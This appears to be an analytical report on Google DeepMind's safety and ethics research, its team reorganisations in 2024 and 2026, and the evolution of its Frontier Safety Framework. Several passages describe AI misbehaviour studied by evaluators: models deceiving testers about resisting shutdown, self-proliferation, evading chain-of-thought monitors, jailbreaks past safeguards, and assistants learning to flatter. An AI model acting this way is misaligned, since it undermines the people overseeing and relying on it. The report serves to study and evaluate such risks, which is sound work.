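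The two largest subjects, which account for 50 of the 80 papers, were also among ASAT's main interests in 2024. But Google DeepMind may not have written most of those 50 papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic. Their final total for interpretability is 19, and the 17 probably comes from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of a programming error. If so, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote five to seven interpretability papers.

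The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent research, and it had developed "Melting Pot", a set of tests for qualities such as cooperation between AI agents. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but their rules excluded it for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title that lacked the required words. With only 80 papers in total, a few such exclusions can change what a company's priorities appear to be.

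The merger, in April 2023, falls almost exactly in the middle of the 31 months that Delaney and colleagues covered. They counted the London laboratory without Google Brain as "DeepMind" before the merger and the combined unit afterwards, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

### A wider count and the fall of 2024

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader scope. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. It includes both work done before a model's release and studies of the model's effects on users and society.

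Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. They found the generative AI papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". Filtering these with a second list of words, including "safety", "bias", "control" and "testing", removed about half. They then used a language model to identify which of the rest dealt with safety and sort them into eight subjects. They name three different OpenAI models in different places as the one they used, so their classification would be hard to repeat exactly.

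They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at Google, for instance, Google received 0.2 of a paper. On this measure, Google DeepMind had 969 generative AI papers over the whole period, compared with 369 for Microsoft, 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's total averages about 185 a year, which is compatible with the company's statement that it publishes hundreds.

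Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's were cited more. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment, testing and evaluation. Google DeepMind also did a noticeable amount of work on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to its interest in selling secure services. Ethics and bias were much more prominent in the universities' research.

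Only about 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with the high-risk uses and harms that Strauss and colleagues singled out, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. On misinformation, they credited the companies with 8 papers and the universities with 53. They argue that companies have the best data on how their products affect people and the least reason to publish findings from it. They therefore recommend that companies open some of this data to outside researchers. But the keyword search behind the 4 per cent figure is narrow, and would miss a paper on persuasion that used another word for it in the title and abstract.

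Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The decline was the largest of any institution except Meta, both in number of papers and proportionally. They suggest that the company was deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that it had moved away from pure research when it took on the Gemini product.

Google DeepMind's decline covers all generative AI papers, and may or may not have included safety papers. The explanation for it also comes partly from the *Financial Times* report, so the count cannot independently confirm the newspaper's account of the motive. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no chatbot to protect, and it is unlikely that several of them lost interest in language models in 2024. More likely, the database had not yet caught up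 with recent papers, or had recorded authors' employers less completely. Some of Google DeepMind's decline may have the same cause, but its steeper fall still points to something particular to the company.

The totals also call for some caution because Strauss and colleagues give the companies' generative AI output, adjusted for authorship, as 1,527 papers in one place and 1,272 in another.

### Counting across the merger

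Comparing the number of "DeepMind" papers before the merger with the number of "Google DeepMind" papers after it does not measure the merger's effect, because Google Brain's authors changed their affiliation in between. Delaney and colleagues' definition has this problem. Suppose DeepMind had published 20 safety papers in the year before the merger and Brain 10, and the combined unit published 24 in the year after. Papers under the DeepMind name would have risen by 20 per cent, while the two groups' joint output would have fallen by 20 per cent.

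Strauss and colleagues avoid this problem by treating Google and DeepMind as one institution from 2020, but this means they also include the rest of Google. Their database has only four papers on content moderation and filtering, and two of those are about Google's advertisements. The people who check advertisements were never part of DeepMind or its safety teams, so a change in their output isn't evidence of the merger's effects.

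Growth also distorts the publication record. ASAT nearly doubled in size between January 2023 and August 2024, and the whole field was expanding. If a team with 90 per cent more people publishes 50 per cent more papers, its output per person has fallen by about a fifth. The fall could be due to product work or stricter review, but it could equally be due to larger projects or new staff who have not finished anything yet.

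Labels also change over time. In Delaney and colleagues' scheme, studies of chain of thought can fall under "honest AI", whereas ASAT now groups them with monitoring and control. The 2024 count included no papers on control, but two years later ASAT had the word in the name of one of its main areas and had published a roadmap for it. Some older work on supervising AI systems would probably be labeled control if it were published today.

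The two counts would treat several kinds of paper differently:

| A paper about | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one person's private data from a language model | Left out, as unrelated to large-scale risk | Counted under privacy and security |
| Racial bias in a chatbot's answers | Left out | Counted under ethics and bias |
| Power-seeking in a game-playing agent with no language model | Counted | Left out, because it is not generative AI |
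| A chatbot that follows instructions more helpfully | Counted only if it bears on large-scale risk | May be counted under alignment |

Keyword searches are a particular problem for DeepMind because much of its early safety research studied game-playing agents in small simulated worlds, and it turned to language models later. A search for "language model" would miss the older work, so DeepMind would seem to have started safety research at about the time it changed its experiments.

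The broad definition also makes it hard to see whether product work is crowding out safety research. Strauss and colleagues include performance benchmarks in their testing category, and their definition of alignment includes making a system functional and helpful. If Google moved researchers from long-term alignment to improving Gemini's answers, its total of safety papers might stay the same. Delaney and colleagues' narrower definition would show such a move more clearly, but it would miss a decline in ethics research because it covers hardly any.

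A fairer test would combine DeepMind's and Brain's papers in both periods, apply one definition of a safety paper throughout, and count papers per researcher. It would also have to cover several years after April 2023 to give embargoed papers time to appear.

### Research without a paper

Even that test would miss a large part of the work. Shah said in August 2024 that Google DeepMind usually did not publish on the practice of safety. Most of this work was operational, making existing methods function in a product, and it rarely led to a paper. Since ASAT has moved towards such work, it should publish fewer papers per person even if reviewers reject none.

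Shah and Farquhar write that most of the team's work on mitigations, the defences Google builds against dangerous uses of its models, is also unpublished. They name the probe paper as an exception but do not give a reason for the lack of publication. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to keep some robustness research to themselves, since a detailed description of a defence can help an attacker get round it. They also thought a company might hide a safety method that made its models more capable, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google left work unpublished to protect the public or its market position.

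Debate is the most surprising gap in the published record. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would concentrate on forms of human feedback with quick benefits and do less work on speculative ideas such as debate. ASAT has instead focused its amplified oversight work mostly on debate, but by July 2026 it had published none of its recent experiments. A new count of published papers would therefore appear to confirm the prediction, even though it was wrong about Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar's own survey refers to about nine publications on monitoring and control and three on amplified oversight.

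They do not explain the delay. The team's early experiments were disappointing, so it may be waiting for better results, and researchers everywhere put off writing up unfinished projects. An internal review could also have delayed publication. A method for training models on tasks too hard for people to judge might be commercially valuable, so a manager could plausibly call it strategic.

In other cases the team had to publish to achieve its aim, because a confidential memo could not have persuaded Google's competitors. Shah and Farquhar believe that ASAT's papers on chain of thought helped to change opinion in the field, where many people had dismissed a model's written reasoning as too unreliable to be useful. They now see tentative agreement across the industry that this reasoning is worth preserving. This is their own judgement of their influence, and other organisations took part in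 the same effort.

The counts also largely omit ASAT's help to outside researchers. Shah and Farquhar say the team advised more than 70 pieces of external work in two years. Delaney and colleagues would normally leave out such a paper unless Google DeepMind had put it on its website, because the first author would usually work elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues would credit Google with a fraction of each paper. If each had ten authors, one of them from ASAT, 70 papers would add seven to Google DeepMind's total.

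## The ethics and responsibility teams and their moves in 2024 and 2026

ASAT has stayed in the unit that builds Gemini since the merger, while Google's ethics and responsibility researchers have moved much more. Some of them joined Google DeepMind in April 2024 because Pichai wanted them closer to the models. In August 2026, the press reported that about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind for the division that handles Google's lobbying.

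When the merger happened, DeepMind had been doing ethics research since it set up its Ethics & Society unit, and Google Research, where the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper took place, had its own Responsible AI teams. 9to5Google reported at the time that Pichai left those teams in Google Research.

### Moving the Responsible AI teams to the models

Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation, a team that checked the company's new projects against its AI principles. In April, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. Pichai did not name those teams, but they probably included Responsible Innovation.

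The memo was mainly about speed. Its largest change to AI research was to move every team that built large models into Google DeepMind, including those still in Google Research. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed in Google Research, they would have worked in a division that no longer built the models they studied. Their move may therefore reflect Google's plans for its models more than its opinion of ethics research.

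Google had also been embarrassed earlier that year when Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes showed Black, Native American and Asian people in place of white people. Google paused the feature, and Pichai called the images "biased" and "completely unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. In his April memo, he wrote that Google needed to be the best at offering "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" products and that it was standardising launch requirements for AI features.

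The two destinations suited different kinds of work. Suppose a model gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect. A researcher in Google DeepMind might trace the fault to the training examples and persuade the developers to change them. A tester in Trust and Safety would more likely find it in a nearly finished feature, when the company could only add a filter, delay the launch or accept the problem. But the tester's manager would not be responsible for finishing the model. By joining Google DeepMind, the Responsible AI teams gained access to the developers but came under a chief executive who had to deliver Gemini.

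Pichai ended the memo by telling employees not to use the company "as a personal platform" or to debate politics there. Google had just fired 28 people after a sit-in against its ties to Israel, Fox Business reports. The warning applied to all employees, but it could have made work harder for researchers whose work included studying the political effects of Google's own products.

### The Responsibility and Safety Council

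Responsibility staff at Google DeepMind had a formal way to raise concerns about a project. The company's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. The page names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs.

A Google DeepMind job advertisement describes a role advising the council. The person hired would work with technical teams, think through the possible consequences of research and its applications, assess how safe the models were and how they affected people in practice, and report the analysis to the council and others at the laboratory. This process works only if technical teams show their plans to responsibility staff early enough to change them. Outsiders cannot tell how often the council stopped or altered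 a project.

### "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants"

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants", the most substantial ethics research from this period, appeared in the same month as Pichai's memo. The 267-page report is by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and more than 50 others, most of them at Google. Gabriel is a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017. Helen King was also an author, as was Allan Dafoe, then one of ASAT's leaders, so the project spanned ethics and technical AGI safety. A report of that length must have taken many months, so it cannot have resulted from the reorganisation of April 2024.

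The report covers assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, such as arranging a holiday. It starts with the technology, safety and misuse, then turns to the relationship between a person and an assistant, including manipulation, trust, privacy and the tendency to treat a machine as human. The last part is about what might happen when much of the population uses assistants, with chapters on cooperation, unequal access, misinformation and jobs.

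Its central idea, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, is that alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. The more common definition covers only developers and users, and gives no guidance when the two want different things.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a table at a popular restaurant. The assistant could book tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine at the last minute, which would suit the user but harm the restaurants and other diners. It could recommend a place that had paid the developer. Or it could ignore what the user wanted and turn down every restaurant that serves alcohol, for the sake of public health. On Gabriel's account, all three would be failures of alignment, even the first, where the assistant does what the user asked, because each favours one party too much at another's expense.

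Gabriel calls one such failure "social reward hacking". An assistant trained to please people may flatter them. If people often prefer flattering answers to honest ones, the reward model learns to score flattery higher, and the assistant learns to flatter although nobody told it to.

The four-party view does not settle how much weight each party should get. People disagree deeply about how far an assistant should restrain its user for the benefit of others. In practice the developer decides, although it is one of the four parties and has money at stake. The framework does at least make this conflict of interest visible, which is useful in a report that a developer paid for.

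There is some evidence that the research influenced Google's products. According to The Next Web, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. DeepMind's Sparrow already had a similar rule in 2022, so the idea predated both the merger and the 2024 report. In slides for a September 2024 event on AI governance, Google DeepMind (2024) presented ethics research and work on severe risks as parts of one effort, listing its paper on AI assistants beside the Frontier Safety Framework and the earlier taxonomy of harms from language models.

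By June 2026 the ethics research had broadened. Arab 48's *مع احتدام السباق العالمي* (2026), which relays a Guardian profile of Gabriel, reports that he had moved on from bias and safety to the effects of AI on the economy, politics and social relationships. Google DeepMind was devoting a growing part of its research to such long-term effects because it thought AGI was near. The article also raises the question of whether the ethics teams could keep up with the pace of product development since ChatGPT. The Next Web's account draws on the same profile, so the two articles count as one source. They are still fair evidence that Google had not simply run down its ethics research in the first three years after the merger.

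### The change of leadership

On 5 August 2026 Google announced its biggest AI reorganisation since the merger, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff that Hassabis was handing over daily management of the laboratory. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice-president and now reports to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams that make the Gemini app and developer tools.

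Google abolished the laboratory's separate chief executive title instead of appointing another chief executive, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Some employees took this as a further loss of influence for the laboratory, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Cai reports in *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google* that a Google spokesperson told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions about the laboratory.

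Hassabis presented the change as a chance to concentrate on how AGI would affect humanity. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up. Alphabet gave no details of what had prompted the moves, Cai reports, but seven people who knew about Gemini's development told Reuters that the moves were connected with the company's wish to regain the lead. Gemini's new flagship model was two months late. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April, Sergey Brin had urged the laboratory to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, which carries the Reuters report. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the Financial Times, says the aim was to turn London's culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products.

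Holger Mueller, an outside analyst at Constellation Research, made a similar point in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). He thought Google was turning from science to managing growth, and called Kavukcuoglu a better manager than researcher. That seems unfair to Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep learning team and led work on WaveNet, its system for generating speech. But his strong research record does not show how he would treat a safety study that got in the way of a launch.

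Safety was already under an executive responsible for a product before 2026, because Hassabis had overseen both research and Gemini since 2023. But Reuters reported in 2025 that he had worked against some plans that might have brought Alphabet more revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If Reuters was right, the laboratory lost a chief who sometimes resisted commercial demands. His successor had the specific task of spreading Gemini through Google's products.

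Jeff Dean left on the same day to found a company. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that were not in its purest financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He was explaining his own plans, not criticising Google's treatment of safety research, but he did acknowledge the constraint that worries the laboratory's critics.

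Pichai and Hassabis did not mention any safety or responsibility team in their messages. At a meeting of the whole unit the next day, staff heard that some teams were moving out of Google DeepMind into the rest of Google, two people told Reuters. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also said that daily work at the laboratory would not change. Shane Legg remained in charge of the technical AGI safety teams, Observer reported in September.

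### Ninety people to global affairs

Three weeks after the leadership change, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that the AI Responsibility team was among those leaving DeepMind. Google was moving it to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the team had roughly 90 people and that the move took place in early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

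The team, whose name gives a poor idea of its work, tests whether Google's models could help somebody make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. The weapons testing concerns deaths on a very large scale and is closer to ASAT's tests for dangerous capabilities than to research on fairness.

ASAT last gave its size in August 2024, as 30 to 50 people. Set beside that range, the 90 people in AI Responsibility make up between 64 and 75 per cent of the two teams together:

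90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 0.64 and 90 / (90 + 30) = 0.75

ASAT has probably grown since, and other groups at Google DeepMind also work on safety, so the true share is lower. Even so, a count that included AI Responsibility would show Google DeepMind losing a large part of its safety staff in September 2026, while a count of ASAT alone would show no loss. A count for all of Google would show no change if everyone stayed.

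Some members of the team objected. They feared that their research would become less independent and that they would be worse placed to spot threats, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an article by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which they thought would make it harder to ask the right research questions.

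Weapons testing illustrates the worry about access. The public version of Gemini may refuse a tester's question about a dangerous pathogen, but the tester cannot tell from this whether the model lacks the information or has it and might reveal it after a jailbreak. To find out, the tester needs a version without the usual safeguards, preferably before release. The psychological research has a similar problem. If the developers plan to let Gemini remember years of conversations, researchers need to hear about it early so they can study whether people become too attached to the chatbot before the feature launches and any harm is done.

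Placing the team in another division does not by itself prevent any of this, since Google could still give it the same model versions and invite it to the same meetings. But researchers learn much of what they know about a project through casual contact with colleagues, and a formal right of access helps only those who already know what to ask for.

A team that reports to Google's lobbyists may find evidence that its superiors would rather keep from regulators. If a study showed that long conversations with Gemini made lonely people lonelier, for example, a legislator could use it to argue for restrictions that global affairs was trying to prevent. But the old arrangement had a conflict too, since the team belonged to a unit under pressure to release Gemini. Companies often put internal auditors outside the department they inspect for this reason. Moving AI Responsibility away from the people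 who set release dates could have made it more independent if Google had chosen a division with less interest in the team's conclusions.

Several members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and the company refused. Their requests suggest that they cared more about staying in the laboratory than about staying with their team. The refusals do not prove that Google wanted to isolate them, since granting every request might have left global affairs with a much smaller team and nobody to run some of the weapons tests. Neither account gives the number of people who asked.

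Helen King reportedly reassured the team about its headcount, computing power and freedom to publish. These were the right subjects to address, since they are three of the areas where product work could crowd out safety research. Google was vaguer in its public statement. It said that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". It made no commitment in the statement on headcount, computing power or publishing, or on access to Gemini developers, which was the team's greatest worry.

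All the accounts of the dispute rely on the Journal's report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. The Journal had seen the email and discussions on an internal message board, which is strong evidence that the move was planned and that people objected. But their fears were predictions about a move that had not yet happened.

### Google's reasons in 2024 and 2026

In both years Google justified a reorganisation by saying that it would bring people closer together. The people were different:

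| | April 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | AI Responsibility, about 90 people |
| New home | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
| Closer to | The place where Google builds its models | Google's other responsibility teams |
| Benefit that Google expected | Clearer accountability, and better feedback between models, products and users | A greater ability to inform the safety of models and products |

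Pichai's reasoning in 2024 was that responsibility researchers work best near the models. By that reasoning, moving them out of the laboratory in 2026 should make them less effective, unless something else changed in the meantime.

Google's brief statement did not address why a team that tests for weapons risks belongs with lobbyists. Google could have argued that a team that checks Gemini in search, phones and office software may work better from the centre of the company than from the laboratory. By August 2026 Gemini was in many of its products, and the Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users. Pichai had accepted part of this argument in 2024, when he told staff that other responsibility teams had gone to Trust and Safety. But it would be a better argument for moving AI Responsibility there too than for placing it with lobbyists.

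Google may have put the researchers near the policy staff because it increasingly saw their work as a matter for governments. Officials want to know whether a model could help a terrorist, and a company needs people who can answer them. That would be a respectable reason, but the move would also change the researchers' audience from developers who can alter the model to officials who need reassurance about it.

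The 2026 move did not simply reverse the one in 2024. Google has not said how many of the 90 came from Google Research in 2024 and how many were at DeepMind before the merger or joined later. It is also unclear whether they included Gabriel's group. Some ethics research may therefore have stayed in the laboratory, and people who moved in 2024 may have moved again.

### The first weeks after the move

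In early October 2026, public evidence was still lacking on whether the team had kept its access and its freedom to publish. Only about a month had passed, too short a time to judge publication. If Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on sensitive papers also covers this team, a study finished in October might not come out until April 2027.

Counts of papers will also be misleading, as they were at the merger, because the authors' affiliation has changed. A better measure would be whether the same people still report unwelcome findings about Gemini after the move. To judge the team's access, it would help to know how long before a release it receives a model, and whether it receives a version without safeguards.

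On 16 September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, an in-house think tank that studies how society should prepare for AGI. Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika run it, and Legg is its editor-in-chief, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*. Its first five articles included an introduction to the institute and a reprint of a framework that Hassabis had published in July. The other three covered warning signs in the reasoning of AI systems, help for workers whose jobs change, and what a better society with AGI might look like.

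These subjects overlap with those of the ethics researchers, and the institute also publishes work by outsiders. Each article carries a notice that its views are not Google's policy, which gives writers some freedom to disagree with the company but does not oblige the company to act on what they write. Writing an essay on the future of work does not require access to an unreleased Gemini model, so the institute cannot replace the tests and user studies that AI Responsibility took with it. Hassabis now has few people reporting to him, although a Google spokesperson told Reuters that his new job included research on the social effects of AGI.

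## The Frontier Safety Framework as a passage from research to company rules

The Frontier Safety Framework has more force within Google than the DeepMind Institute's essays, because other teams have to follow its procedures. ASAT led the first version, drawing on research that DeepMind staff had begun shortly before the merger.

### From a list of dangers to tests on Gemini

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked how a developer could find out whether a model might cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper appeared in May 2023, a month after Google announced the merger, but an online discussion of its topic took place in February. Ten of the 21 people who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes.

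"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" separates the question of whether a model could cause extreme harm from whether it would. For the first question, it lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, persuasion, help with weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's control and pays for computers to run copies of itself. The second question is harder because a model may tell a tester that it does not object to being shut down and still resist when it gets a real opportunity. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that a criminal used it or that the model itself was misaligned.

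Shevlane and colleagues also advised managers, though some of their advice would be hard for a company in a hurry to follow. They said developers should treat worrying results as a reason to delay or pause training, and should avoid firm promises to customers about launch dates. Developers could also have a testing team that was independent of the model's builders and reported directly to company leaders. Regulators or the industry could set a minimum testing period before release.

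Competitors were ahead in testing their models at that point. ARC Evals, an outside group now called METR, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was working on tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

The Frontier Safety side of ASAT then built a larger set of tests, which it described in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" (2024). It tried them first on Gemini 1.0. The Pro and Ultra models attempted to persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations, and Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 gives results for three other areas:

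- For cyberattacks, the researchers gave the models a command line and set them capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled when the task needed longer exploration and planning.
- For self-proliferation, software agents running on the models tried to acquire resources and improve themselves. They were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks.
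- For situational awareness, the researchers gave the models a reason to alter the computer systems around them. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice that they could.

These results come from an early generation of Gemini and do not apply to current models. The team later tested Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, and in August 2024 it judged its own tests of Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

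A pass-or-fail test can hide how close a model is to success. Suppose an attack takes ten consecutive steps. A model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that manages each step 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in three. Testers who counted only completed attacks would see almost no danger for a long time and then a sudden rise. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explain in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the 2024 research therefore included ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, along with predictions from expert forecasters. Google DeepMind built its company-wide warning system on this work.

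### Four versions in two years

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Seven critical capability levels, for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended standard of security for each misuse level; a written safety argument before release; a section on misalignment; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
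| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; criteria for accepting a risk; safety reviews for some large-scale uses inside Google |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels for less severe risks; tighter security against misuse |

Google DeepMind acknowledged that version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* was unfinished. The framework had five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for public use, but no rule for which level applied to which danger. A model able to help an amateur develop a known biological weapon would need more protection, for example, but the framework did not specify how much. The company aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

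The company published this version a few days before an AI summit in Seoul. One early reader, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the company had just rushed to publish in time and would soon follow with something stronger. The next version took almost nine months. It also came out about a week before a summit, this one in Paris, as Semafor noted in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Outside deadlines may have influenced the timing as much as research did.

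Version 2.0 filled much of the gap. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adopts a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Anyone who steals the parameters may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The company recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do all of AI research by itself at a competitive cost.

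According to Shah and Farquhar, this version also made Google DeepMind the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. At the first of two levels, a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that nobody can rule out that it could undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is an automatic monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. At the second level, a model could also evade the monitor, and the company could offer only further research. Version 3.0 still describes these levels as exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them.

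Manipulation took much longer to get from research into the rules. It was on the list of May 2023, and the team tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion, but no critical capability level covered it until September 2025, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced one in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. It applies to models that somebody could use to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. Self-proliferation, by contrast, had its own level in version 1.0, under autonomy, but the company removed that level in version 2.0 because it thought the section on misalignment now covered most of the danger.

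The tracked capability levels of April 2026 address a weakness of any system with a single high threshold. A model just below a critical level could do significant damage without triggering the strongest procedures. Under version 3.1, such a model gets a proportionate assessment and its own safeguards, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. Shah and Farquhar add that these levels carry lower governance obligations.

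### How the framework deals with cyberattacks

The researchers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and by what route. In one 2024 threat model, an amateur wanted to disrupt something like a power grid. Such attacks require expertise at many stages, and an AI system could help with the difficult ones. In the 2025 version, the attackers were a fairly well-resourced group, and the researchers worried that the group would attack more often if each attack cost less.

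The researchers use this to derive the critical capability level, the minimum ability a model would need to make the harm possible. A model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it cuts the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. For example, a model would reach this level if it cut the cost of such an attack from $1 million with those tools to $100,000.

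Testers cannot measure that saving directly without attacking somebody, so they set the model exercises and give it extra software of the kind an attacker might use. They place an alert threshold below the critical level. Version 1.0 had a formula for the gap between the two. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold. (Effective compute combines a model's size, data, computing power and algorithms into a single measure.) The alert was supposed to go off before a model came within a factor of six of the critical level. If the critical level were 60 units, a model would have to trigger the alert by 10. A model with 9 units might not trigger it, but the next test would come at 54, before the model reached the critical level.

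This protects the public only if progress is smooth and the testers have correctly judged where the danger begins. The company also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.0 replaced both figures with an intention to test regularly. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind assesses the risks before the first public release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially better. The newer rule is easier for a company with many products to apply, but outsiders can no longer check the company's testing against a number.

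When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which may include more tests, stronger safeguards or both. In 2025, for example, the company tested more often and sped up work on safeguards because a model's cyber ability had jumped, although the model had not reached the critical level (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025).

If a model reaches the level, the developers have to build safeguards against that misuse. These can include training the model to refuse, monitoring (for which Google now uses probes), checking users' identity, and rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses. The developers then write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It might rest on a high refusal rate, the failure of known jailbreaks, and evidence that few people attempt such attacks. Before general release, what the framework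 calls the appropriate corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate. Staff revise it after release as they learn more.

The company also needs to protect its models' parameters. Version 2.0 recommended only RAND's level 2 for cyber, partly because defenders would also gain from better AI and partly because stronger security would slow innovation more. Fourteen months later, version 3.1 raised the standard to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that do not work for a state. The company thus tightened a standard that it had first set lower partly to avoid slowing innovation.

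The procedure has become routine since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyberattacks in much the same order: threat models, the capability level, tests by outsiders and a conclusion. Safeguards have a separate chapter.

### Conditions and exceptions

Successive versions of the framework were more precise about safeguards, but their language on pausing deployment or development became less definite. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add measures to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" such a hold. The passage on response plans in version 3.0 does not mention one.

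The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists conditions under which a risk counts as acceptable. A model that meets none of them should not go on sale, so the company can still stop a release. But most of the conditions require judgement, and the company concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. For misuse, the conditions on safeguards apply only to external release, not to further development. For models that could speed up AI research, they also apply to large-scale use inside Google, where such a model could do damage before release.

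One consideration is what competitors have already released. If another company's model is as good at cyberattacks and has weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own model adds little to the danger. This is sensible for a single release, since a criminal would use the other model, but it is risky as a policy for a whole industry. If one company's safeguards block 90 per cent of attacks and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60 per cent, the first company could relax to 60 per cent and still claim to have added little risk. A third company could then make the same argument about the second. The comparison is only one factor among several, but it depends most directly on how the race between companies is going.

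Google DeepMind acknowledged this dependence in February 2025, writing that some safeguards would be much less useful to society unless everybody adopted them, and that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether" other organisations did the same. A laboratory that wanted to protect the public could honestly hold this view, because one careful company cannot prevent a careless one from going ahead, but a laboratory could also use it as an excuse not to adopt the safeguards.

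### The argument over commitments

Critics objected to the first version within days. One critic titled their response *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. In August 2024, ASAT conceded that commentators were right that the framework contained no commitments. It explained that the science was at an early stage and best practice would have to change, and added that what mattered was whether the company actually did the work.

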